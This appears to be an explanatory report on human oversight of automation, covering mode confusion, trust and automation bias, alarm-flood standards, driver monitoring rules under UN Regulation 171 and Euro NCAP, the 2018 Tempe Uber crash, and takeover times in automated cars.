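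*Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) applies the idea to a syringe driver, a pump that gives patients medicine slowly. SPARK is a version of the Ada programming language whose tools can prove properties of a program. The software stores the pump's state separately from the state of its screen and lights, and one procedure keeps the two synchronised. The developer can then check that each pump state produces the required message, although a nurse may still misunderstand a correctly displayed message.

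Other researchers are trying to make the user model more realistic. *A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction with Fuzzy Logic* allows for vague user beliefs and tests the method on a gear lever that Fiat Chrysler introduced in the mid-2010s. The lever sprang back to the centre after each movement, so its position did not show whether the car was in park. Accidents led to a recall of over 1.1 million vehicles. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) learns a state machine from a simulation of human thinking, then corrects it when joint simulations expose mistakes. This could reduce the guesswork in user models, but the learned model can only be as accurate as the simulated person.

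### Requirements for modes

The interface should announce automatic mode changes that affect what the operator has to do. Sarter and Woods suggest using sound or touch, because operators' eyes are often busy. The announcement should state the consequence, such as "speed not controlled", and not just the name of the new mode. A warning for every change to hold mode on the 777 would also sound during normal descents, and pilots might learn to ignore it. The low-energy alert proposed by the NTSB is better suited to the danger because it would account for speed, altitude and engine response time.

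States that behave differently should look different whenever the difference affects the operator's task. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends permanently displaying the current mode, its goals and the conditions that will end it. Numbers should also look different when they mean different things. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner on which a descent angle of 2.5 degrees and a descent rate of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same on the display. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who confuses the two may descend about four times as fast as intended.

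Designers should also limit the number of modes, counting combinations as well as individual settings. Fewer modes leave less to display, teach and check, and after flight 214 the NTSB called for a less complex design as well as better training. Removing modes has a drawback, because experienced operators use the variety. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, most of the experienced pilots chose quick panel settings to intercept a course near the ground and the programmed mode for an unplanned descent at 29,000 feet, where they had more time. A sensible rule is to keep a mode only if operators need it for an identifiable task, and to remove any state that exists only because two functions interact.

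## Trust, overreliance and alarms

An operator who knows which mode the automation is in still has to decide how far to rely on it. A ship's officer can accept the autopilot's course without looking at the radar, check it every minute, or switch the autopilot off. The right choice depends on how well the autopilot performs in the current conditions.

### Use, misuse and disuse

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley defined use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating functions without regard for the effect on people's performance. Bainbridge had made a similar complaint earlier.

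In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) give examples of misuse and disuse. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See explain such cases partly by trust, which guides people when a system is too complex to understand completely. Trust is calibrated when it matches the automation's reliability in the current situation. A supervising driver with calibrated trust relaxes a little on a motorway with fresh lane markings and watches closely at roadworks. Because this trust changes with the situation, a single rating such as "seven out of ten" is a poor measure of calibration. A person on standby needs a different kind of trust, which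 concerns whether the car will alert them in time when it needs help.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and they do not always match. An officer may distrust the autopilot but leave it on because three other jobs are waiting. Anyone testing an interface should therefore record both what operators do and how much they trust the system.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) found that trust had an average correlation of +.41 with features of the automation and +.16 with characteristics of the person, which correspond to about 17% and 3% of the variation in trust. Designers can thus influence trust a good deal, but a feature that raises trust improves calibration only if people previously trusted the automation too little.

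### Complacency and automation bias

A complacent operator looks at the raw data too rarely. Suppose a gauge shows a fault for ten seconds and the operator glances at it every *T* seconds. If *T* is more than ten, the chance that a glance falls within those ten seconds is 10/*T*. Even an operator who reads the gauge correctly every time catches only 80% of faults when glancing every 12.5 seconds, and 25% when glancing every 40 seconds.

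Automation bias occurs when an operator follows automated advice despite having contrary evidence. For example, an officer may see an echo on the radar and still accept the computer's message that the way is clear. A more noticeable radar screen would help an officer who rarely looks at it, but it would do less for one who looks and still defers to the computer.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) argues that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. For example, a ship's officer can look straight at a radar echo without thinking about what it means. The distinction is still useful in design, because getting people to look at information is a different problem from getting them to weigh it.

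Some of the clearest figures on automation bias come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise gave only partial protection. The researchers chose the error rate, so a real product might mislead people more or less often.

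In ship-steering research by Pharmer and colleagues, students followed an aid's advice 75% of the time when it was correct and 57% of the time when it was wrong. In one experiment, the aid made more errors in the harder encounters. Real automation plausibly does the same, in which case operators would get the worst advice when they are least able to check it.

### The classic monitoring experiment

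*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the method, which used 24 participants in a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored four gauges.

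Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the automation corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the displaced pointer and press a key. In the constant condition, the automation detected the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9 of the 16. In the variable condition, the number alternated between 14 and 9.

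After the fourth block, participants with variable automation detected more than 80% of the faults the automation missed, while those with constant automation continued to detect few of them. The constant-automation participants improved when the experimenters shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, but they did not catch up. Whether the constant automation caught 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference, so its unchanging behaviour seems to have mattered more than its reliability, at least within that range.

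Across the two experiments in the 1993 paper, with 40 participants, the gap in failure detection appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, the gap disappeared and people detected failures very efficiently however the automation behaved, which suggests that complacency depends on competing tasks. The instructions in the 1992 report told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, so some neglect of the gauges may have been sensible. The experiment measured the effect of that neglect but did not establish how often an ideal operator would have checked them.

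Overreliance can cancel out the benefit of better automation. If automation catches 9 of 16 faults and a person catches 80% of the rest, together they catch about 91% of the faults. That is more than the 87.5% caught by automation that detects 14 of 16 faults with nobody monitoring it.

### Robots, cars and artificial intelligence

A more recent experiment with an industrial robot suggests that looking often may not be enough to catch a robot's errors. Participants searched circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked the ones it found. The robot missed five defects. People working with it found an average of 3.3 of these, compared with 4.2 for people working alone, The Jerusalem Post reported. Both groups looked at almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their effort as high. Linda Onnasch, a senior author of the study, said it is much harder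 to tell whether people have processed what they see than where they are looking. This would also limit what a gaze-tracking camera could show about an operator's attention.

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, published in 2026, followed drivers through repeated trips with a reliable system that they had to supervise. Their trust rose slightly in the early sessions and then levelled off. When the system failed at the end of the last drive, 19 of the 22 drivers intervened only after passing a speed limit sign, and were by then over the limit. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two of the 22 hit the obstacle. These figures do not separate the effect of accumulated trust from the difficulty of the event.

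People clearly still rely too much on newer machines, but neither experiment compared AI with simpler automation. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, Macnamara argues that people may be especially prone to complacency with AI because it adapts to new inputs and often imitates expert judgement. This is plausible, but her commentary is about research software and offers no new data.

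AI that slowly gets worse is a particular problem because operators may not notice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants used a diagnostic aid whose reliability declined over four blocks of cases. Their average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03, but only 12.5% reported noticing the decline, rising to 37.5% when they were asked directly about changes. Participants who made their own diagnosis before seeing the aid's advice also became less confident in their judgement, although their judgement had not got worse. For a ship or a power plant, a running record of how often the automation has been right would be a safer basis for trust than the operator's impression.

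### How often an alarm is true

Designers who cannot count on people to monitor usually add an alarm. An alarm has to separate hazards from harmless variation using imperfect measurements, which makes it a signal-detection problem. It can detect a hazard, miss one, sound falsely or correctly stay silent. Let *p* be the share of checks in which a hazard is present, *h* the probability of an alarm if there is a hazard, and *f* the probability of an alarm if there is none. The probability that an alarm is true is

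*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a collision monitor detects 99% of hazards, gives a false alarm in 1% of safe checks, and meets a hazard in 1 of every 1,000 checks. In 100,000 checks, it detects 99 of the 100 hazards and gives 999 false alarms in the 99,900 safe checks. Only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms are true. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and find that they often occur because nobody considered how rare the hazard was when setting the alarm.

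The designer can raise the alarm threshold, but the alarm will then miss more hazards. The table assumes that the monitor's readings follow two bell curves with equal spread, one for safe checks and one for hazards. The last column also assumes that the share of alarms operators act on equals the share that are true, which psychologists call probability matching.

| Threshold | Hazards detected | Hazards missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Hazards the operator acts on |
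|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 999 | About 9% | About 9 |
| Medium | 94 | 6 | 100 | About 48% | About 46 |
| High | 82 | 18 | 10 | About 89% | About 74 |

Operators therefore deal with the fewest hazards when the monitor is most sensitive. This case is pessimistic because operators who can check an alarm by glancing through a window need not ignore nine out of ten alarms. Where they cannot check quickly, an engineer who counts only the hazards the monitor misses may choose the worst setting.

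A high threshold is also dangerous, because the 18 missed hazards trigger no alarm and an operator who has learned to depend on the alarm may not be watching for them. If operators did respond to every alarm, the low threshold would be best whenever one miss did more harm than about 180 false alarms, as it easily could if a miss meant a collision.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts on the physical world, describes the same trade-off in robots that predict their own failures. It recommends judging a monitor by its missed failures, false alarms, warning time and intervention costs, not by accuracy alone. Accuracy alone would rank the collision monitor, at 99%, below a monitor that never sounded an alarm, at 99.9%. The survey also notes that a check on a robot's sensors and hardware may raise no alarm when the robot picks up the wrong cup.

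Designers can reduce the trade-off by improving the sensor or limiting where the alarm operates. If the same monitor ran only in places where 1 in 50 checks involved a hazard, about 67% of its alarms would be true. It would give no warnings elsewhere, so the operator would have to know where it was off.

### Alarm floods in control rooms

A control room may have thousands of alarms, and one fault can set off dozens. If a power plant's seawater pump stops, the operators may get alarms for low flow, rising condenser temperature, rising pressure and then the turbine shutting down. All of these alarms are correct, so better sensors would not reduce their number. In 1994, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

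The main standards for alarms are ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682, an international standard that closely follows it. Both reserve the word "alarm" for a condition that requires a timely response from the operator, so a message that a pump has started usually belongs in a log. For each proposed alarm, the plant has to document the likely cause, the consequence of doing nothing, the corrective action and the time available, and it should reject any alarm that has no corrective action.

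Alarm priority depends on how serious the consequence is and how quickly the operator has to act. With three priorities, the standards suggest that about 80% of alarms should be low, 15% medium and 5% high. If half were high priority, the label would no longer help an operator choose what to do first.

The standards also recommend limits on the rate of alarms for each operator:

| Average rate | Likely to be acceptable | Most that is manageable |
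|---|---|---|
| Per day | About 150 | About 300 |
| Per hour | About 6 | About 12 |
| Per ten minutes | About 1 | About 2 |

At the maximum acceptable alarm rate, an operator has five minutes for each alarm. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood, and a plant should be in flood less than 1% of the time. A plant can meet the daily average and still overload its operators, because they can manage 150 alarms spread over a day but not 140 in fifteen minutes. The alarm rate during disturbances is therefore a better test of an interface than the daily average.

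The standards allow two ways to reduce an alarm flood. Software can suppress alarms that follow predictably from a known event, such as the low flow after a pump stops, and operators can temporarily "shelve" a nuisance alarm. Either method can hide a second, unrelated fault, so the display should list what is suppressed and bring shelved alarms back after a set time.

These numerical targets come more from industrial experience than from controlled experiments. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues identify a gap in research evaluating such support for control room operators in process plants. The targets are a reasonable starting point, but meeting them does not prove that a crew can handle a particular plant's worst disturbance.

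### Comparing the remedies

Showing how confident the automation is did not improve people's use of its advice in the experiments by Pharmer and colleagues or Tatasciore and colleagues. Confidence figures also need calibrating, because a display of "90%" misleads people unless the automation is right nine times out of ten when it shows that figure.

Warnings have a weak effect while people are using the aid. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified images made of dark and light cells. On images for which the AI gave wrong advice, the error rate was 35% without a warning and 32% with one, compared with only 4% for unassisted participants. The warning helped more in a second phase, which tested whether participants had picked up the AI's bias, and lowered the error rate from 24% to 15%. Reminding operators that they are responsible may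 not help. Macnamara cites research in which people who felt more responsible relied more on an algorithm.

Experiencing a failure has a stronger effect, but it can wear off quickly. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put drivers in a simulated SAE Level 3 car. Their trust dropped immediately after a failure but later recovered fully, and they monitored more only while the failure lasted. The same drivers had monitored more during a high-risk drive than during an earlier low-risk one, so people adjust their monitoring when they can see the danger.

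A single failure during training is therefore unlikely to keep an operator alert for years. Repeated exposure to changing performance, as in the variable-reliability group of the classic experiment, is more promising. No one should make a working autopilot less reliable to provide that exposure, but a training simulator can vary its failures every few months. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes, however, that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Repeated practice with failures probably does more to make operators monitor the automation than to make them overrule its bad advice.

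Likelihood alarms use several grades to indicate how probable a hazard is. The three thresholds in the collision example could divide the same 1,098 alarms into three grades. The top grade would contain 82 hazards and 10 false alarms, so about 89% of its alarms would be true. About 11% would be true in the middle grade and only about 0.5% in the lowest, which would contain about 900 false alarms. The lowest-grade alarms could appear silently on a screen. The operator would know which alarms to respond to immediately, and the monitor would still detect 99 hazards.

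Likelihood alarms also have the best direct evidence of all these remedies. In a 2014 laboratory experiment, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey found that people with graded alarms complied with them more than people with on-off alarms did. They also performed better, both in responding to alarms and in a simultaneous second task. It is less certain whether this holds for a crew facing hundreds of alarms.

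A control room that uses graded alarms has to show likelihood separately from priority, because a 10% chance of losing reactor cooling is more urgent than a probable fault in a car park light. If one colour scale stands for both, operators cannot tell whether red means "almost certain" or "act now".

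## Checking that a supervisor is paying attention

Graded alarms help only with hazards that the automation has detected. They do not help when the motorway car follows an old lane marking, an error that the supervising driver has about 1.3 seconds to correct. However, the car can check beforehand that the driver is watching the road.

Manual driving has a built-in check on attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) cites research showing that people who steer by hand have to look at the road and correct the steering at least every three seconds. A driver who reads a phone for much longer than that leaves the lane. When a partially automated car steers itself, the driver can read for ten seconds and usually nothing happens, even though the system still depends on the driver to watch the road.

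### What drivers do when the car steers

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combines 41 studies that compared manual driving with SAE Level 2 automation. Of these studies, 19 took place on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. The table gives the differences as standardised mean changes, which are average changes relative to the variation in the data. A change of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

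| Measure | Change with partial automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower, not significant | 0.15 lower to 0.08 higher |
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Side activities, all studies | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |
| Side activities, simulators | 0.76 more | 0.48 to 1.03 more |
| Side activities, real roads | 0.11 more, not significant | 0.07 less to 0.29 more |

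The result for gaze is the most reliable. It did not differ significantly between roads and simulators, it held when Vasta and Biondi excluded glances at the instrument panel, and a test found no sign of publication bias. The result for side activities, such as texting, is much weaker. The overall average depends largely on three simulator samples, and the same test suggested that studies with large effects were more likely to be published. However, in two of the road studies, drivers who already had experience with Level 2 systems engaged in more side activities when the automation was on. Studies of first-time users may therefore underestimate these activities.

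The workload result differs from earlier findings. In 2014, de Winter and colleagues averaged drivers' ratings of their own workload from 32 studies, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The averages were 43.5% for manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% when the car also steered. In 12 studies, drivers with both adaptive cruise control and automated steering completed 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car display as manual drivers. But those averages included systems that did not need constant supervision, and most of the studies used simulators.

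Vasta and Biondi left out such systems and added physiological measures and reaction times. Drivers rated manual driving as clearly more demanding than supervising only when both conditions included a side task (a difference of 0.58, against 0.06 without one). Without a side task, supervising a car seems to feel about as demanding as driving it.

De Winter and colleagues also found that automation could improve drivers' situation awareness when they had a reason or an instruction to look for objects around them, but reduced it when they turned to other tasks. This is the best argument for monitoring drivers, because the benefit of automation depends on what they pay attention to.

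### From a hand on the wheel to a stopped car

A driver monitoring system usually works in five steps:

1. A sensor in the steering column measures the small twisting forces that hands apply, or a sensor in the rim detects touch.
2. A camera facing the driver, usually with infrared light so that it works at night, tracks the head, eyes and eyelids.
3. Software compares the direction of gaze with the areas that matter for driving and times how long the driver has looked elsewhere or let go of the wheel. When a timer runs out, it classifies the driver as disengaged.
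4. The car shows a warning, then adds sound or vibration.
5. If the driver still does not respond, the car slows down and stops.

Each type of sensor has different weaknesses. A torque sensor may not register hands resting lightly on the wheel, and a weight hung from the rim can produce the same reading as a hand. A touch sensor detects light contact but not where the driver is looking. A camera that tracks only the head will miss a driver who faces forward but looks down at a phone. Eye tracking can detect that glance, but it may fail when dark sunglasses, a hat brim or a long fringe covers the eyes.

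No common sensor can detect a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for driver control assistance systems, states that monitoring systems cannot currently assess cognitive disengagement directly. A preoccupied driver may even look more attentive than usual. De Winter and colleagues cite evidence that people's gaze varies less under higher mental workload, so a driver absorbed in a difficult phone call may stare steadily ahead, and a camera that checks only gaze direction would classify that driver as attentive.

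Designers can try to infer attention from behaviour, but the signs are ambiguous. Researchers often measure workload by asking drivers to respond to a light or vibration every few seconds. A slow response normally suggests that driving is taking up most of the driver's capacity, but Vasta and Biondi point out that it can also mean the driver has too little to do and their attention has drifted.

### The timings in Regulation 171

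Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel once their hands have been off it for five seconds, or up to ten seconds if it can confirm that the driver is looking at the road. It must add sound or vibration within ten seconds of that first prompt.

The limits on looking away from the road are tighter. The Official Journal of the European Union (2025) contains a later version of the rules, the 01 series of amendments, which allows hands-free driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h. In that mode, the first request to look at the road must come within 5 seconds at speeds up to 60 km/h. The limit then falls linearly to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h, so it is about 4.1 seconds at 100 km/h. The table adds up the longest delays the rules allow for a driver who looks away and never looks back.

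| Step | Hands-on driving | Hands-free at 130 km/h | Distance covered, hands-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 126 metres |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 6.5 seconds | 235 metres |
| Instruction to take control | 13 seconds | 11.5 seconds | 415 metres |
| Car begins its response to an unavailable driver | 18 seconds | 16.5 seconds | 596 metres |

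Even the first request comes too late for a driver who is looking away and has 1.3 seconds to correct a steering error. Monitoring can only make this situation rarer by discouraging long glances away from the road. Shorter limits would discourage more of these glances but also cause more false alarms.

A timer for single glances can also miss a driver who is looking away most of the time. The regulation lets a car treat the driver as attentive again after a glance at the road of as little as 0.2 seconds, if the manufacturer considers that sufficient in the situation. With a simple five-second timer, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and look up for 0.2 seconds, spending 96% of the time looking away without receiving a warning.

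The regulation therefore also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances. Under the 01 series, if the driver responds to a request and then looks away for at least one of the next two seconds, the car must repeat the request immediately. The car must also respond when the driver's gaze has not moved for a long time, which may catch some drivers who stare ahead without paying attention.

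The 01 series also has a stronger penalty for persistent inattention. The original regulation required the car to withhold assistance for the rest of a drive only if it had begun its response to an unavailable driver more than once. The 01 series requires a lockout of at least 30 minutes after one such response, after at most two instructions to take control, or after at most three escalated requests within 30 minutes. This gives a driver who wants the assistance a reason to watch the road even when nothing seems to be happening.

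The regulation leaves much of the warnings' design to manufacturers. A University of Leeds report on driver attentiveness describes a three-stage animation in a BMW, a light strip that flashes red in a Cadillac and a console that flashes blue in a Tesla. A driver who changes cars may have to learn a new signal for the same instruction.

### Hands-free driving and the 2026 amendments

The UN rules have expanded in stages. *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025), by the road safety organisation European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), reports that delegates first limited hands-free driving and lane changes started by the car to motorways, and required hands on the wheel for the lane changes. The 02 series also covers manoeuvres that the car starts on other roads, and on motorways it allows such manoeuvres while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

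The UN committee that votes on these rules adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). It was not yet in force in early December. An adopted amendment takes effect unless enough countries object within six months (European Commission, 2025), so the series will probably take effect in January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) also lists a late change that set 1 September 2029 as the date from which countries can refuse type approvals, presumably those granted under earlier versions.

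A related proposal would extend hands-free driving under the 01 series to "highway-like" roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, these roads have at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions and no level crossings or junctions. The UN working party on automated vehicles sent the proposal for a vote in November 2026.

Supporters have mostly argued that these systems are useful. Slides by Bocharov (2021) list the industry's requests, including hands-free systems and manoeuvres started by the car, alongside major causes of crashes such as speeding, short following distances, poor judgement and disengaged drivers. Assistance with speed and distance clearly addresses the first two causes, but it is less clear why drivers would need to take their hands off the wheel to get that benefit. Doing so might also worsen disengagement, another of the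 listed causes.

A better argument for hands-free driving is that hand position is a poor measure of attention. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, or watch the traffic with their hands in their lap. The 01 series gives hands-free drivers less time to look away at high speed, so allowing hands-free driving under that limit could improve supervision. But hands in the lap take time to reach the wheel. If that takes half a second, the driver with 1.3 seconds to correct a steering error has 0.8 seconds left to notice it and decide what to do.

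Norway's delegate welcomed the stricter monitoring in the 02 series but, as GlobalAutoRegs records, had reservations about bringing assistance so close to automated driving. China's delegate asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them, and Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the task force replied that each series added new uses and did not correct safety problems in the previous one, which explains why the rules changed so often but not whether anyone had evaluated their safety. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) shows that Norway asked again in May, about the safety benefits of the "highway-like" category.

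The European Transport Safety Council has objected more strongly. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026) argues that looking at the road does not guarantee readiness to act, and that the driver remains fully responsible for manoeuvres the car initiates. It also criticises the EU's lack of a central agency to investigate crashes involving these systems. Mütze's *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* called for the UN to prohibit both functions at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe.

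The objection about attention is sound and rests on a fact acknowledged in Regulation 171. But it also applies to hands-on driving, so it does not by itself show that hands-free driving is worse. Vasta and Biondi compared Level 2 with manual driving, so their results do not settle this either. The objection is stronger against manoeuvres that the driver does not have to confirm. Each time a driver approves a lane change, the car gets some evidence of attention, and the 02 series allows manufacturers to do without that evidence in more places. Regulators should have asked for a comparison of the two designs before extending the rules. Manufacturers must report safety-critical events to their approval authorities, so better evidence may follow.

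### Euro NCAP's tests

Type approval sets a minimum, and consumer ratings can reward manufacturers for doing better. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, gives up to 30 points for driver engagement, 25 for monitoring and five for the driving controls. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2024) sets out the tests that apply from January 2026 for both manual and assisted driving. That version was still open to minor changes.

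The protocol distinguishes states that a driver can end at once from those that need rest or recovery:

- A long distraction is a single look away from the road of three to four seconds.
- A short distraction is a series of glances that add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. Phone use is a separately scored form of it.
- A microsleep is an eye closure of one to two seconds, and sleep is a closure of three seconds or more.
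- A driver is unresponsive if their gaze does not return to the road within three seconds of a distraction warning, or if their eyes stay closed for six seconds.

The system can also earn points for detecting drowsiness and impairment from alcohol or drugs.

Testers check "owl" movements, in which the head turns, and "lizard" movements, in which only the eyes move. The system has to work for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all skin tones and for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres. It is allowed to fail when the driver wears very dark sunglasses, but it then has to inform the driver within ten seconds. This requirement is useful for any monitor, because a driver who doesn't know that monitoring has stopped may rely on a warning the system can't give.

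For most distractions, half of the points depend on how the car adjusts its safety systems. While the driver is looking away, the forward-collision warning or automatic braking must act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than for an attentive driver, which gains 7.2 metres at 130 km/h. For glances at the mirrors, cars earn points only for this earlier response, so the protocol does not encourage manufacturers to warn drivers for checking the traffic. Adjusting the safety systems also avoids part of the problem with warnings, since it helps even if the driver does not react.

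### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and one employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it, the same task a Level 2 driver has.

According to the NTSB's 2019 investigation report, the automation detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It changed its classification several times, discarding the record of her earlier movements each time, and so failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency action, to limit false alarms, so the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 63 km/h. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency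 braking to turn off while Uber's system was driving.

The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for roughly five seconds and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The length of that last glance shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Suppose the car was travelling at 70 km/h, the operator needed 1.5 seconds to react to a warning, and she then braked at 8 m/s².

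| Warning after looking away for | Time left before impact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 3 seconds | Car stops about 5 metres short |
| 4 seconds | 2 seconds | Impact at about 54 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 1 second | No time to brake |

A glance within Euro NCAP's range for a long distraction could therefore lead to either a near miss or a severe collision, depending on its length. The five-second limit for hands-on driving in Regulation 171 would not have helped with this glance. A check on accumulated glances might have helped much earlier, because the operator looked down for about a third of the drive, which matches Euro NCAP's threshold for short distractions of ten seconds in every 30. A lockout could have ended the automated drive well before the car reached Herzberg.

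The car had a camera that recorded the operator, but Uber's managers could only review the footage afterwards, and they rarely did. The company had also reduced the crew from two people to one, which removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address complacency among the contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car and added a system that monitored their attention in real time.

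## Handing control back to a person

Attention checks help keep a supervising driver's eyes on the road. A standby driver is allowed to look away, so the automation has to give them time to get ready before it hands over control. Researchers call the transfer a takeover, whether the system requests it or the person starts it.

### Six stages and a time budget

Suppose the motorway car is approaching roadworks, and the person in the driver's seat is watching a film. A successful takeover has six stages:

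1. Noticing: the driver hears the request over the film.
2. Looking up: the driver's eyes move to the road.
3. Understanding: the driver sees that the lane is closing and that a faster car is coming up in the next one.
4. Deciding: the driver chooses to slow down and move in behind the faster car.
5. Acting: the driver takes the wheel, finds the pedals and starts to brake.
6. Stabilising: the driver brings the car to a steady speed and position in the new lane.

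Let *W* be the warning time, from the start of the request to the moment when the automation can no longer drive safely. Relying on the driver is reasonable only if

*W* > *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ + *t*₅ + *t*₆ + *M*,

where the six times are those of a slow driver and *M* is a safety margin. If the designer cannot meet this condition, the machine must supply its own fallback. The times below are assumptions for illustration, and the distances are for a steady 130 km/h.

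| Stage | Typical driver | Slow driver | Slow driver's running total | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 54 metres |
| Looking up | 0.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 108 metres |
| Understanding | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds | 8 seconds | 289 metres |
| Deciding | 1 second | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 361 metres |
| Acting | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12.5 seconds | 451 metres |
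| Stabilising | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 16.5 seconds | 596 metres |

The typical driver takes over in 7.5 seconds, so a ten-second warning leaves 2.5 seconds to spare. The slow driver has only just decided what to do after ten seconds, when the car has travelled 361 metres at 130 km/h. With a two-second margin, the slow driver needs 18.5 seconds, or 668 metres at that speed. If the car can detect the roadworks only from 250 metres away, it can give 18.5 seconds of warning only below about 49 km/h.

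Adding up a slow time for every stage may overestimate the total takeover time. If each stage independently had a one-in-twenty chance of being that slow, all six would be slow together only once in 64 million takeovers. But the stages are not independent, because a tired driver is likely to be slow at most of them. Some stages also overlap, as when a hand moves to the wheel while the eyes are still searching the road. Measuring the whole takeover with tired, elderly and inexperienced drivers is therefore better than adding up separate results.

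Some drivers will not be ready to take over even after a long warning. If a fleet makes a million takeover requests a year and drivers are ready in time for 99% of them, they will not be ready for the other 10,000. A longer warning reduces this number, but only a fallback that does not depend on the driver can deal with a driver who has fallen asleep.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These times generally end when the driver first intervenes, so they exclude the time the driver then needs to stabilise the vehicle.

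Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Response times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so a designer who adds the same two seconds to every average will leave too little time in the conditions where drivers are slowest.

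Most research on handing control back to drivers concerns emergencies. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton reviewed such experiments and found that drivers had an average of 6.4 seconds' warning and took an average of about 3 seconds to respond. They then asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was wrong, as they might before a planned motorway exit.

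| Situation | Time to resume control | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiments, mostly urgent | 2.96 seconds (mean) | Not comparable |
| Self-paced, after watching the automation | 4.56 seconds (median) | 1.97 to 25.75 seconds |
| Self-paced, after reading | 6.06 seconds (median) | 3.17 to 20.99 seconds |

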